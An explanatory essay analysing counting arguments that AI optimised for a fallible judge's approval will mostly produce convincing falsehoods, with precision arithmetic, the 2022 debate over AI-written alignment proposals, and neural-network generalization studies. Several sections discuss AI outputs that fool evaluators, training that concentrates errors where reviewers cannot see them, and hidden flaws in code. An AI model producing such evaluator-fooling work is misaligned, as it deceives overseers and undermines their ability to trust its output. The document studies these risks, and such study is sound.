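# Counting Arguments About Convincing but False AI Outputs

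## The argument and its arithmetic

A counting argument is an inference from "there are many more Xs than Ys" to "we will probably get an X". Writers on AI safety have made counting arguments about several things, including the goals that a trained AI might end up with. In one version, developers optimize an AI to produce outputs that a judge of limited ability will accept. Outputs that merely look correct to that judge vastly outnumber correct ones, so the AI will almost always produce a convincing error. If the inference is sound, people should be wary of giving AI any work that they cannot fully check. The usual example of such work is AI safety research, and participants in a 2022 online exchange about AI-written research proposals put numbers on the argument.

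An *output* is anything an AI can submit for judgment, such as an answer, a proof, a program or a research proposal. The *judge* is whatever accepts or rejects the output. It may be a person, a test suite (a set of automatic checks on a program), a reward model (an AI that scores outputs) or some other AI. The *generator* is the system that produces the outputs, and for present purposes a list of the probabilities of each possible output describes it completely. A *convincing falsehood* is a wrong output that the judge accepts, whether or not there was any intent to deceive. An example is a program with a bug that the tests miss.

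In February 2026, mathematicians released First Proof, a challenge of ten research-level problems whose answers they at first kept encrypted. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten and warns that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In the counting argument's terms, the model is the generator, the attempts are the outputs, and the experts are the judges. Scientific American reported that most of the submissions, from all entrants, looked like "very convincing nonsense", and that experts soon began to question several that had seemed credible. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI counted at least five of its own proofs as likely correct after hearing from experts, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong. Convincing falsehoods are therefore fairly common, but at least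 five likely correct proofs out of ten is far more than the "almost never" that the counting argument predicts.

### The premises

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. The judge makes mistakes, so it would accept some wrong outputs.
2. Being correct is a further demand on top of looking correct.
3. In a large space of possible outputs, each further demand removes most of the remaining candidates.
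4. Optimization for acceptance lands among the acceptable outputs in proportion to their number.

Premises 1 to 3 together imply that correct outputs are a tiny fraction of the acceptable ones. Premise 4 turns this proportion into a prediction about an AI: if 999 in every 1,000 acceptable outputs are wrong, the AI will produce a wrong one 999 times in 1,000.

Premise 1 is hard to deny unless the judge is perfect. Premise 2 is nearly as safe, but it implies only that correct outputs make up some fraction of the acceptable ones, and that fraction could be nine tenths. The argument needs Premise 3 to establish that the fraction is small. The reasoning is that most strings of characters are not English, most English texts are not proofs, and most texts that resemble proofs prove nothing, so each new requirement greatly reduces the number of candidates. That is often true, but it fails when the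 earlier requirements already cover most of the new one. For example, every whole number divisible by both 2 and 3 is also divisible by 6, so adding divisibility by 6 as a requirement removes nothing.

One of the two standard replies is that judges reject more falsehoods as they look harder, so with enough scrutiny (time, help and expertise spent on a single output), looking correct comes to include most of what being correct requires. This reply attacks premise 3, and for a judge who never errs it would also refute premise 1. There is some evidence that scrutiny can have this effect for proofs. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), ordinary AI judges repeatedly and confidently passed invalid proofs, while an AI agent that checked each proof strictly, step by step, found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid ones. The agent accepted eight of the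 eleven valid proofs and stalled on the other three, which relied on unstated conventions. Ten invalid proofs is a small sample, though, and a judge that missed a quarter of all invalid proofs would still catch all ten about one time in eighteen.

The other reply is that premise 4 is false, even if the counts are right, because no real search draws evenly from all possible outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) traces premise 4 to the classical theory of probability, in which Pierre-Simon Laplace defined the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all "equally possible" cases. John Maynard Keynes, who disliked the idea, later named it the principle of indifference. It assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when we know of no reason to favour one over another. Critics have long complained that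 "equally possible" can only mean "equally probable", which makes the definition circular.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, applied this objection to AI. They were responding to a counting argument about motives, which concluded that training would probably produce AIs that secretly scheme. They point out that dice land evenly on their six faces because people build them to do so. The same principle, applied to the angles at which a die might come to rest, predicts dice balanced on their corners. Counting outputs raises the same difficulty. A single bad argument is counted thousands of times if proofs are counted as texts, once for each way of wording it, but only once if they are counted as arguments. "Evenly" means something different in each case, and we can't tell from either count which proofs a given AI tends to write.

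### Precision

Three rates are enough to replace the counting with something that people can measure. The *correct share*, p, is the fraction of the generator's outputs that are correct before any judging. The *true-acceptance rate*, τ (the Greek letter tau), is the fraction of the correct outputs that the judge accepts. The *false-acceptance rate*, f, is the fraction of the generator's wrong outputs that the judge accepts; papers usually call it the false positive rate. The quantity everyone cares about is *precision*, the fraction of accepted outputs that are correct:

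precision = τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

The numerator is the share of all outputs that are correct and get through. The denominator is that share plus the share of all outputs that are wrong and get through.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured the two acceptance rates for a pool of eight AI judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. If a generator produced 1,000 answers to problems like these and 100 were correct, a judge with those rates would accept 93 correct answers and 459 wrong ones, so precision would be about 17%. With the same acceptance rates, precision would be about 65% if 500 of the answers were correct and about 94% if 900 were.

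The formula does not include the number of possible outputs. Whether the judge would accept ten wrong answers or 10^100 makes no difference unless the generator is likely to produce them. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen et al., 2025) proves a similar result for two common ways of sampling several answers and keeping one. For a given question, the accuracy of the final answer depends only on how often the generator is right and on the judge's two error rates at each level of strictness. A counting argument can only help us guess p and f when nobody has measured them, and the guess is no better than premise 4.

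The value of f depends on both the generator and the judge, because f is the fraction of the generator's wrong outputs that the judge accepts. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with the original tests as the judge and a more thorough set of tests as the truth. The same original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, the strongest of the group by this measure. Presumably a weak model's mistakes tend to break a program outright, while a strong model's mistakes show up only in cases the tests don't cover. Better generators therefore raise precision by increasing p but also lower it by increasing f.

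### A proof with fifty steps

A toy model shows how the counting argument produces enormous numbers and how easily they disappear. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, each with one right option and an average of k wrong alternatives that the judge would also accept. A proof passes if the judge would accept every step, and it is correct only if every step is right.

Each step has 1 + k acceptable choices, and choices at different steps combine freely, so about (1 + k)^50 proofs pass. Exactly one of them is correct. A process that picks uniformly at random from the proofs that pass therefore has about a 1/(1 + k)^50 chance of picking the correct one.

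| Wrong alternatives accepted per step (k) | Proofs that pass | Chance that an evenly drawn one is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10^15 | about 10^-15 |
| 0.1 | about 117 | about 0.9% |
| 0.01 | about 1.6 | about 61% |
| 0.001 | about 1.05 | about 95% |

With k = 1, the counting argument looks unanswerable, since a million billion proofs pass and all but one are wrong. With k = 0.01, or one tolerable error per hundred steps, a passing proof is more likely to be correct than not. Making the judge a hundred times stricter per step raises the share of passing proofs that are correct by a factor of several hundred trillion. The reply about scrutiny therefore gains as much from the exponent as the counting argument does.

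With the same careless judge (k = 1), a different generator might get each step right 99% of the time. In the worst case, every slip it makes is the one wrong alternative that the judge accepts, so all its proofs pass and the judge filters out nothing. The chance that all 50 steps are right is still 0.99^50, or about 60%. The judge would accept a million billion wrong proofs, but this generator rarely writes any particular one of them. Drawing evenly from the proofs this judge accepts amounts to tossing a fair coin at each step between the right continuation and the wrong one, which does not plausibly describe a system that has learned any mathematics.

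The two improvements can also be combined. If a judge catches nine in ten of the 99% generator's errors at each step, about 95% of the proofs that pass are correct.

When proofs are drawn evenly, precision does not depend on the size of the space, and the three rates make it clearer why. Suppose there are ten conceivable ways to take each step: one right, one wrong but acceptable to the judge, and eight that the judge would reject. Drawing evenly from all 10^50 conceivable proofs gives p = 10^-50, τ = 1, and f of about 10^-35. Despite this very low false-acceptance rate, precision is only about 10^-15, because p is lower still. With a thousand conceivable ways to take each step, the space is 10^100 times larger, but p and f both shrink by that factor, so precision stays the same.

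Two features of the model favour the counting argument. First, it allows only one correct proof, although real theorems have many. Only the ratio of wrong to right continuations matters, so if each step had ten right continuations for every wrong but acceptable one, the correct share under even drawing would be the same as in the k = 0.1 row. Second, the model spreads the judge's blind spots evenly over the steps. If all 50 tolerated errors were at one difficult step and the other 49 steps were checked perfectly, 51 proofs would pass instead of 10^15.

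Lengthening the proof has the opposite effect. Over 500 steps, the generator that is right 99% of the time at each step produces a fully correct proof only about 0.7% of the time. To get back to 60%, it would need to be right 99.9% of the time at each step. Both replies reduce the number that the exponent acts on but leave the exponent in place, so a long enough output can undo the gain.

### When training changes the generator

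The toy model holds the generator fixed while the judge sorts its outputs. Training for acceptance, however, uses the judge's verdicts to change the generator, so p and f change too.

In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for certain outputs so that it produces them more often, and they commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Dorner and colleagues studied an idealized case in which the reward is simply acceptance by the judge. They proved that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the optimal solution approaches the original model with all the rejected outputs removed. The accepted outputs keep their relative probabilities, so if one was a thousand times likelier than another before training, it still is afterwards. Premise 4 therefore fails even for a perfect optimizer of this kind, because it produces acceptable outputs in proportion to how likely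 the original model was to produce them, regardless of how many there are.

That is less comforting than it sounds, because after such training the judge accepts everything the model produces. f has risen to 100%, and the judge can no longer distinguish the model's correct answers from its wrong ones. The new correct share equals the old precision. If the generator was right half the time, and the judge had the MATH-500 acceptance rates and always gave the same verdict on the same output, ideal training would yield a model that is right about 65% of the time.

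Actual training need not stop at that ideal point. Without a penalty for drift, training for acceptance alone does not favor one acceptable output over another, and where the model settles depends on the details of the training. It may learn habits that generally win approval, such as a confident manner, and carry them into answers that it would once have got right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), writing from the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that optimizing for human approval concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, so they expect training to raise f. They offer this as an argument, not a measurement, and it leaves open what happens to p. If f doubles while wrong outputs become ten times rarer, the model's accepted answers are still more reliable than before, but if f doubles and p stays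 the same, they are less reliable. Someone who saw only the judge's verdicts could not tell these cases apart, because the share of outputs that the judge accepts can rise in both.

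## The 2022 dispute over AI-written alignment proposals

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, suggested that people could build an AI just capable and trustworthy enough to do alignment research. That AI could then work out how to align its successors, so people would not need to solve the whole problem themselves.

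The plan depends on people being able to judge the AI's work. Leike thought they often could, because it is easier to see that an alignment idea is promising than to come up with one. Leike asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future language model would look like, or the best of 1,000,000. If people can recognize a good proposal, perhaps with help from an AI they trust, existing training methods might be enough. One of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from people's ratings. Leike added that if people can't recognize good proposals, nobody will adopt human researchers' ideas either.

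A link to the post on the forum LessWrong started a long argument in the comments. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that rewarding strategies for looking promising to a reviewer also rewards those that fool the reviewer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, replied that the size of the problem depends on the field. In mathematics, and often in physics and computer science, recognizing a good result is far easier than producing one, while in some other fields everything depends on complicated judgments. Christiano thought alignment was somewhere in between.

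Wentworth argued that evaluation is easy in those fields because people have found precise, robust formulations of what they study, which alignment doesn't have yet. Christiano answered that robust formulations are themselves easier to recognize than to invent. Both could be right, because a researcher who would recognize a good definition might still judge the proposals that need it poorly until someone supplies it.

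### The two counts

Christiano asked whether the critics expected AIs to be much better at persuasion than at alignment, or whether they thought that even a human who set out to write a convincing proposal would find it easier to trick the reader than to be right. Wentworth answered with a counting argument. Among all possible ten-page documents, some would look like good alignment proposals to a human evaluator, and some of those would also be good. Wentworth argued that in a high-dimensional space, any further constraint that isn't simple shrinks the set exponentially, so documents that look good and are good must be exponentially rarer than documents that look good. Giving the evaluator assistance would make little difference to this argument.

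Another commenter, apparently the researcher Thomas Kwa, illustrated the same idea with numbers. Each bit halves the possibilities, so a 10,000-bit text is one of 2^10,000 possible strings. Kwa supposed that 2^1000 of these are coherent English, 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2^100 are correct proposals. With these invented numbers, one promising proposal in 2^100 is correct, or about one in 10^30. An AI that selects only for appearance has practically no chance of finding a correct one. Kwa concluded that the AI also needs 100 bits of selection toward truth.

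That phrase has an exact meaning. Suppose the generator is 2^s times as likely to write any given correct proposal as any given proposal that is promising but wrong. With 2^100 correct proposals and about 2^200 wrong ones, the odds in favour of a correct one are 2^(100 + s) to 2^200, which gives

precision = 1 / (1 + 2^(100 − s))

At s = 100, a promising proposal is as likely to be right as wrong. It is right about 0.1% of the time at s = 90 and about 99.9% of the time at s = 110. Raising s from 90 to 110 bits therefore turns a nearly useless generator into a dependable one, and each bit beyond that roughly halves the remaining errors.

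Favouring each correct proposal by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, takes only 100 bits of selection. By Kwa's figures, getting from arbitrary strings to coherent English takes 9,000 bits, and language models do that routinely. At eight bits per character, a 10,000-bit text is about 200 words long. If a generator prefers the right word to the wrong one by 1.4 to 1 at every word, those preferences multiply to about 2^100 over the whole text.

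But this calculation overstates how strongly the generator favours correct proposals, because it assumes that a wrong proposal goes wrong at every word. A proposal with a single faulty sentence differs from a correct one at perhaps 20 words, so the same preference disfavours it by only about 10 bits. A capable generator's errors would mostly be near misses of this kind. The number of near misses the reviewer would accept therefore matters more than the 100-bit total, and neither count includes that number.

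Kwa thought that further selection for appearance could not supply the 100 bits, but that something else plausibly could. In Kwa's account, people who seek the truth reach only a tiny fraction of possible persuasive ideas, and most of those they reach are true. An AI that followed the same process would be aligned enough.

### Exponential shrinking

Wentworth's heuristic is a stronger form of premise 3, and it can fail even when the earlier requirements do not cover the new one. For example, any document can be read as one very long whole number, and we could require that number to have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. This constraint is not simple, and the space of documents is very high-dimensional, yet the constraint removes only about half of the documents, however long they are.

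A set shrinks exponentially when its members have many separate chances to fail. Kwa's 100 bits would fit a case in which a correct proposal has to meet 100 requirements that the reviewer does not check, and each one eliminates half of the remaining proposals. That is possible if passing the reviewer's checks gives no evidence about the unchecked requirements. But if a proposal that passes the checks has a 99% chance of meeting each unchecked requirement, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The reviewer is then missing about 1.5 bits instead of 100.

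The result for the 50-step proof also depended far more on what happened at each step than on the number of steps. Nobody in the thread estimated how strongly looking good and being good are linked for alignment proposals. Wentworth's remark about missing formulations is a reason to expect a weak link, and it supports the pessimistic conclusion more strongly than the counting argument does.

### Human authors

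Christiano replied that the counting argument applies just as well to people. Most possible documents that would persuade a reader are wrong no matter who writes them, so by the same argument, people who try to write convincing proposals will nearly always produce persuasive errors. Christiano found this "kind of true and kind of not true" and suggested that it would be better to estimate the danger by asking how delegating the work to sociopathic humans, or to humans with slightly different strengths, would go than by counting documents.

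Wentworth answered that human authors, unlike readers of the finished document, have introspective access to the process that generates the proposal, so they can trust the process and not just the output. An author who shows that process well can pass some of this assurance on to readers who know what to look for, because it is harder for a human to fake a whole train of thought than a conclusion. Since an AI's thinking would probably be very different from ours, Wentworth expected an AI to find it easier to fake a train of thought that humans can follow than to actually think that way.

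This distinction is reasonable, but it abandons the counting argument. If human authors are exempt from the argument because of how they arrive at their proposals, then the ratio of 2^200 to 2^100 never determined what they would write, and by the same reasoning it doesn't determine what an AI will write. The remaining claim is that training an AI for approval will favour faking over honest work. That claim could be true, and it was Wentworth's original objection to Leike.

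Christiano also complained that the argument gave the same answer however good the human judge was, and took this as a sign that the count was "untethered from the key considerations". Wentworth replied that the judge's intelligence was not a key consideration. Christiano then restated the disputed position as the claim that evaluation is no easier than generation, and that this stays true as the evaluator improves, until the evaluator is basically perfect. This seemed obviously wrong to him. Wentworth agreed that this claim was the crux of their disagreement.

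The formula for precision supports Christiano on this point. If better judgment cuts the number of convincing falsehoods from 2^200 to 2^110, the AI needs 10 bits of selection toward truth for even odds instead of 100, even though the judge would still accept 2^110 wrong proposals. Wentworth is right only if judges improve too slowly to make that kind of difference.

Leike sided partly with each of them. He agreed that, in the long run, people will find it very hard to tell good AI-written proposals from ones that only look good, but he distinguished a strong claim from a weak one. The strong claim is that people, without help, can avoid accepting any bad proposals, though they may also reject many good ones. More computing power can make up for those rejections. If the judge accepts one correct proposal in a thousand and no wrong ones, the AI can write thousands. Leike thought the strong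 claim was probably false, though perhaps true for the first AIs able to do useful alignment research. The weak claim is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. Leike was optimistic about the weak claim, and *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) repeats that evaluation is easier than generation, for alignment research as in many other domains.

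### Longer reviews

Christiano thought that fooling the judge is obviously easier when evaluations are short. When evaluations are long and similarly well-informed critics point out holes, he thought it soon becomes easier to do good work, though this depends on the kind of work. Another participant asked whether the 2^200 persuasive proposals were supposed to survive a week of study by someone like Christiano, or only a quick look during training.

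Assuming that people can always find the truth eventually, the commenter answered with a sliding scale. There might be 2^300 proposals that are persuasive in a training loop, 2^250 that still persuade Christiano after a day of thought, 2^200 after a month and 2^150 after five years. The commenter believed the core point still applied. Combined with Kwa's figure of 2^100 correct proposals, the scale implies the following requirements for the generator.

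| Review | Persuasive proposals | Bits toward truth for even odds | Bits for 99.9% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loop | 2^300 | 200 | 210 |
| One day | 2^250 | 150 | 160 |
| One month | 2^200 | 100 | 110 |
| Five years | 2^150 | 50 | 60 |

These figures are invented, but they imply a rate at which scrutiny removes falsehoods. A month is about 30 days, or 4.9 doublings of review time, so losing 50 bits between a day and a month means losing about 10 bits per doubling. Five years is 60 months, or 5.9 doublings, which makes about 8.5 bits per doubling. The reviewer would have to be extraordinarily effective, eliminating all but one in several hundred of the surviving falsehoods each time the review time doubles.

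After five years, there are still 50 bits left to remove. This takes another 4.9 doublings of the review time at the faster rate and 5.9 at the slower rate, so the number of persuasive proposals would fall to 2^100 after roughly 150 to 300 years of review.

A review that would take one person 150 years would take 100 people a year and a half if they could divide the work without losing much, and AI critics might do some of it faster. It is uncertain whether alignment proposals can be reviewed this way, because some flaws become visible only to someone who has understood the whole argument. The starting point matters just as much. With the same rates of improvement but 2^150 persuasive proposals after a day instead of 2^250, a month would be enough. Nothing in the exchange favours either starting point, so the scale shows how the pessimistic conclusion could survive long reviews but gives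 no evidence that it does.

### Cryptography and philosophy

Leike had argued that if people can't evaluate alignment proposals, they will have trouble getting good human proposals adopted. A commenter who was apparently Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, expected instead that people would be too easy to convince, because they readily accept informal arguments that look good but contain hidden flaws. Dai argued that formalizing an argument is very difficult and provides limited help, since someone still has to argue informally that the formal concepts match the things people care about. Dai cited the history of philosophy and of cryptography. Dai also asked how people would know when it was safe to stop looking for flaws and run the AI, even if they learned to distrust convincing arguments.

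Christiano accepted that people often make mistakes, but he had no doubt that it is easier to recognize a good cryptosystem, an attack, or a good argument that a formalism is inadequate than to generate one. He thought that many of the failures Dai had in mind involved fairly obvious gaps, and that cheap AI labour would have prompted people to look for something better.

Dai replied with the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Cryptographers spent years learning which attacks a cipher has to withstand, and Dai guessed that designing AES after that took perhaps a tenth as much effort. Even then, they didn't know that AES was secure, because they didn't know all the possible attacks or how to prove it safe. If they ever learned to recognize a secure cipher for certain, finding one would be trivial compared with the work that led up to that point.

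Dai and Christiano disagree partly because they count the work of evaluation differently. Dai includes all the work of learning to judge ciphers, while Christiano compares the work of judging one cipher with the work of inventing it. Once a field has learned to judge proposals, it can use that knowledge in every later review. For alignment, though, Dai's way of counting may be more relevant, because the field is still learning. Dai also thought that cryptography is easier than alignment and that philosophy is the better comparison. Critics have had plenty of time to find flaws in philosophical arguments, and philosophers' long disagreements suggest that scrutiny can continue for centuries without settling which arguments are sound.

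Dai's examples show that reviewers accept bad arguments and that some flaws survive for a long time, but they don't support the enormous ratios. If accepted ciphers were drawn uniformly at random from all the persuasive ones, nearly every accepted cipher would be broken, and the examples don't show that.

### Imitating researchers

Several commenters distinguished honest mistakes from errors that optimization has selected because they get past a reviewer. A human proposal may well be wrong, but its author probably didn't search for the most convincing wrong proposal. People who accept human work rely partly on the author's good intentions, even when they can't tell safe proposals from unsafe ones.

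One commenter replied that reinforcement learning on human evaluations creates pressure to fool the evaluator, but that a developer could instead train a model to imitate existing alignment research. Its outputs would contain convincing falsehoods about as often as human research does now, and it could still speed up the work substantially. The commenter allowed that the model might have goals of its own, which is a separate problem. Another comment made a similar point about models that only predict the next word. Training rewards them for predicting their data accurately, not for pleasing a reviewer, although training them on their own outputs could bring that incentive back.

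This is the thread's most direct objection to premise 4, since an imitator gives each proposal roughly the probability that a human researcher would give it. However, a perfect imitator is as reliable as the researchers it copies, and no better at the problems they cannot solve. Leike hoped to get more than that by taking the best of 1,000,000 ideas, but keeping one idea in a million reintroduces about 20 bits of selection for whatever impresses the reviewer. That is much less than the hundreds of bits in Kwa's example, but it is enough to pick out an error that an imitator makes only once in a million attempts.

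### Programs that halt

In a separate post, Wentworth disputed the general principle that verification is easier than generation. The principle draws heavily on computer science, where most experts believe that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Those problems belong to a class called NP, which by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth argued that the principle therefore amounts to saying that verification is easier than generation among problems where verification is easy.

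Outside that class, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. Writing a program that halts (eventually stops running) is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

Christiano answered that most people's confidence in checking comes from everyday life. They find it easier to review a paper than to write one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Christiano thought the halting example showed only that borderline cases can be hard to judge. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and someone brings you one that is 6.0000001 inches, you don't need a better ruler, because you can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, if you can't tell whether a program halts, you can ask for one that obviously does.

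Sending the program back lowers τ to keep f low. A judge might accept only programs without loops or recursion, which never repeat a step or call themselves. All such programs halt, so the judge accepts no falsehoods, but it also rejects many good programs. Leike accepted the same tradeoff when he said that more computing power can make up for rejected proposals. The method needs a class of outputs that are both useful and plainly correct. Such a class is easy to find for halting programs, but nobody in the dispute described one for alignment proposals.

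Wentworth thought that an adversarial author looking for something that fools the checker may also fool the person behind the checker, who can only send work back for problems they notice. He said reviewing papers feels easier than writing them because reviewers don't have to catch everything. If missing an error carried a death sentence, he said, almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review. Christiano replied that under the same penalty nobody would be competent to write papers either. He thought delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

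They also disagreed about software security, where a defender has to check a whole program because an attacker can hide a single flaw anywhere in it. Christiano accepted this but said that once someone has found a flaw, others can usually confirm it quickly, so AI critics could do the searching and people could check their claims. He had looked at entries from a contest for code that hides malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly soon after someone pointed it out. Wentworth objected that people would mostly fail to notice the flaws that nobody can confirm, so the lack of recorded examples is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano proposed looking for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and using fields where an actual attack eventually shows whether a flaw exists.

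That test is sensible and would measure something the counts leave out. But a critic who finds a real flaw has shown only that this proposal is bad. As another commenter noted, fixing every flaw an AI reports doesn't establish that the code now does what its owner wants. To establish that, someone has to know how often the critics miss real flaws.

### The case against outsourcing

Wentworth returned to the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), this time using household goods as the example instead of counting documents. Wentworth expects that a close study of almost any object in the house, from the refrigerator to the keyboard, would show it to be worse than it should be in ways the buyer had not noticed. A desk and chair, for instance, may put the neck at an awkward angle, and by the time the neck hurts the cause is no longer obvious. Manufacturers have little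 reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects the same with alignment work. The people delegating it don't fully understand what they want or what to pay attention to, so they will receive work with important flaws they cannot see.

A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* replied that Wentworth was refuting the claim that evaluation is easy, when the claim at issue was only that it is easier than generation. The commenter argued that the refrigerator example counts against delegation only if making a better refrigerator is easier than noticing the flaws in an existing one, and a buyer who misses those flaws would do far worse trying to build one. Wentworth responded that the comparison hardly matters for AI risk, because even one property that people need for their survival and cannot easily verify is enough to block outsourcing.

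This argument is more robust than the count of ten-page documents because it assumes only one blind spot and doesn't rely on exponents, but it also proves less. If reviewers cannot check some necessary property, precision can be no higher than the fraction of accepted proposals that have it, and that fraction might be 1% or 99%. A 1% failure rate may be unacceptable when a failure could kill everyone, but an AI with that failure rate is very different from one that almost always produces a convincing error. Wentworth put "approximately-zero probability" on Christiano being basically right about verification, but in the same post he gave a significant chance that people will successfully outsource most alignment work anyway.

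Later writers have mostly divided the question by type of research, as Christiano did in his first reply. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) is most optimistic about the kinds of alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods. A commenter on the essay objected that people can ultimately use revenue and other objective measures to tell whether an AI is capable, but must rely on fallible human judgment to tell whether it is aligned. Bowkis and colleagues likewise see the danger in "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and which people systematically misjudge.

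## Neural networks that could memorize but generalize

The figures in the 2022 dispute were invented, and nobody can check them against real alignment proposals. But people can test the same inference on neural networks, where it leads to the wrong answer.

A neural network computes its answers using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, usually by gradient descent, a long series of small changes that tend to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. A network that fits these training examples generalizes if it also gets new ones right, and overfits if it doesn't. In the counting argument, the network corresponds to the AI output, the training examples to the judge, and an overfitted network to a convincing but false output.

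In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope parody the counting argument by applying it to overfitting. In the parody, a network that generalizes has to get new examples right, while one that overfits may do anything on them, so there are far more ways to overfit and training should almost always produce an overfitted network. Their example is a network that other researchers trained to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set contained 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 complete tables of answers agree with all 992 training answers, and only one of them is correct on every problem. A table picked uniformly at random from these would get about one new problem in 20,000 right, yet the trained network generalized.

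The parody also implies that larger networks should do worse on new examples because they can represent more bad functions, but in practice wider networks usually do better.

### Bad solutions next to good ones

Training might succeed only because networks can't represent the bad functions. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, ruled this out. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points in a spiral pattern, and saved its weights after every tenth pass through the training data. From each saved setting they started a second search with a "poisoned" loss (the loss is the number that training tries to reduce):

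poisoned loss = (1 − β) × loss on the training examples + β × penalty for right answers on other examples

The other examples came from the same source as the training examples, and β set their share of the mix. Minimizing this loss means fitting the training examples while getting the others wrong. Huang and colleagues found weights that did both close to every saved setting. These networks had near-perfect training accuracy but scored below 53% on new points, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training had passed near these networks but ended with perfect training accuracy and 98.5% on new points. On photographs of house numbers, a normally trained network scored 97.1% on new images and a poisoned one 28.2%, although both fitted every training image.

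Huang and colleagues explain the success of ordinary training by the volume of the regions around good and bad solutions. They measured how far the weights could move from each solution in 3,000 random directions before the loss passed a cutoff. For the house numbers, the region around a good solution was at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than the region around a bad one. Modest differences in width can produce such large differences in volume because every weight adds a dimension. In a network with 270,000 weights, a region that is 9% wider in every direction has about 10^10,000 times the volume.

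Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, later worked on better estimates of these volumes. They again found a smaller region around a poisoned image classifier than around a normal one, though they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, got noticeably smaller regions by adding mislabelled images amounting to only about 3% of the training set. All these measurements concern the region around one solution at a time, so they don't show whether bad regions are numerous enough to fill most of the space together.

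### Functions and weight settings

Belrose and Pope blame the parody's failure on the principle of indifference, the idea behind premise 4. The probabilities it gives depend on how the cases are divided. If the cases are "the network generalizes" and "it doesn't", the principle gives generalization a 50% chance, but if the cases are functions, it gives almost none. They report that most philosophers consider the principle false. Michael Huemer is an exception, though he would apply it only to the variables that explain the others. Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's version too, but it suggests that counting weights is better than counting functions, since a network's weights determine its function and not the other way round.

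Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, made a related objection in the comments on their essay. Suppose the training data are points on a straight line. Many different programs compute that line, and anyone can make more by adding comments or other text that does nothing. Hubinger argued that a count has to include all of them, rather than treating the line as one solution against endless ways to memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. He accepted that counting functions wrongly predicts overfitting, but said that the counting arguments he favoured were about weight settings, which he thought nobody understood well enough to count effectively.

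A toy calculation shows how the better count can favour generalization. Suppose programs are 1,000 bits long and the true rule takes up 100 of them. The other 900 bits are free, so one program in 2^100 computes the rule. Call a program bad if it errs on at least 10% of new cases. A bad program gets each randomly chosen training example right at most 90% of the time, so on average no more than 0.9^n of the bad programs fit n examples. Programs that compute the true rule always fit. The formula for precision then gives a minimum for the share of fitting programs that aren't bad:

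precision ≥ 2^−100 / (2^−100 + 0.9^n)

With 600 examples, the guaranteed share is only about 0.2%. With 700 it is about 99%, and with 1,000 the exceptions are at most one in 2^52. The number of ways to memorize the data doesn't appear in the formula. As in the reply about scrutiny, each new example removes bad programs, here at a known rate of at least a tenth of those remaining on average. After enough examples, the true rule's small share is larger than the combined share of the bad programs that are left.

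Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a result of this kind for actual networks, with weights drawn uniformly at random from those that fit the data. They assume that some small network, of width w and depth d, closely approximates the true rule. For each small network, a larger one of width W and depth D has an enormous volume of weight settings that compute nearly the same function. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error on new cases is then at most proportional to wdWD/n. This bound depends on the size of the smallest adequate network as well as the one in use, and choosing a network that is too large raises it relatively little.

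Simple functions have the advantage, whether or not they are true. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, attribute this to how a network's structure turns weights into functions. Earlier researchers had found that random weights generalize if they fit the training data. Teney and colleagues could reproduce this with a different loss, but not with a network structure they had designed to lack the usual preference for simple functions. Huang and colleagues also built a problem on which the preference hurts. They arranged red and blue dots so that a circle separated them. When the gap between the colours was wide, training found the circle. When they narrowed the gap, the circle passed so close to many dots that slight changes to the weights would misclassify some of them, and training settled on worse boundaries.

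### Drawing weights at random

The "guess and check" procedure can separate the effect of volume from that of the training method. It draws every weight at random and keeps the network only if it fits all the training examples. Because it samples the whole weight space, it also accounts for the number of bad regions. It is extremely slow. A classifier that guessed by coin flip would correctly label 16 examples with two possible labels once in 65,536 attempts on average, and each further example would double that number.

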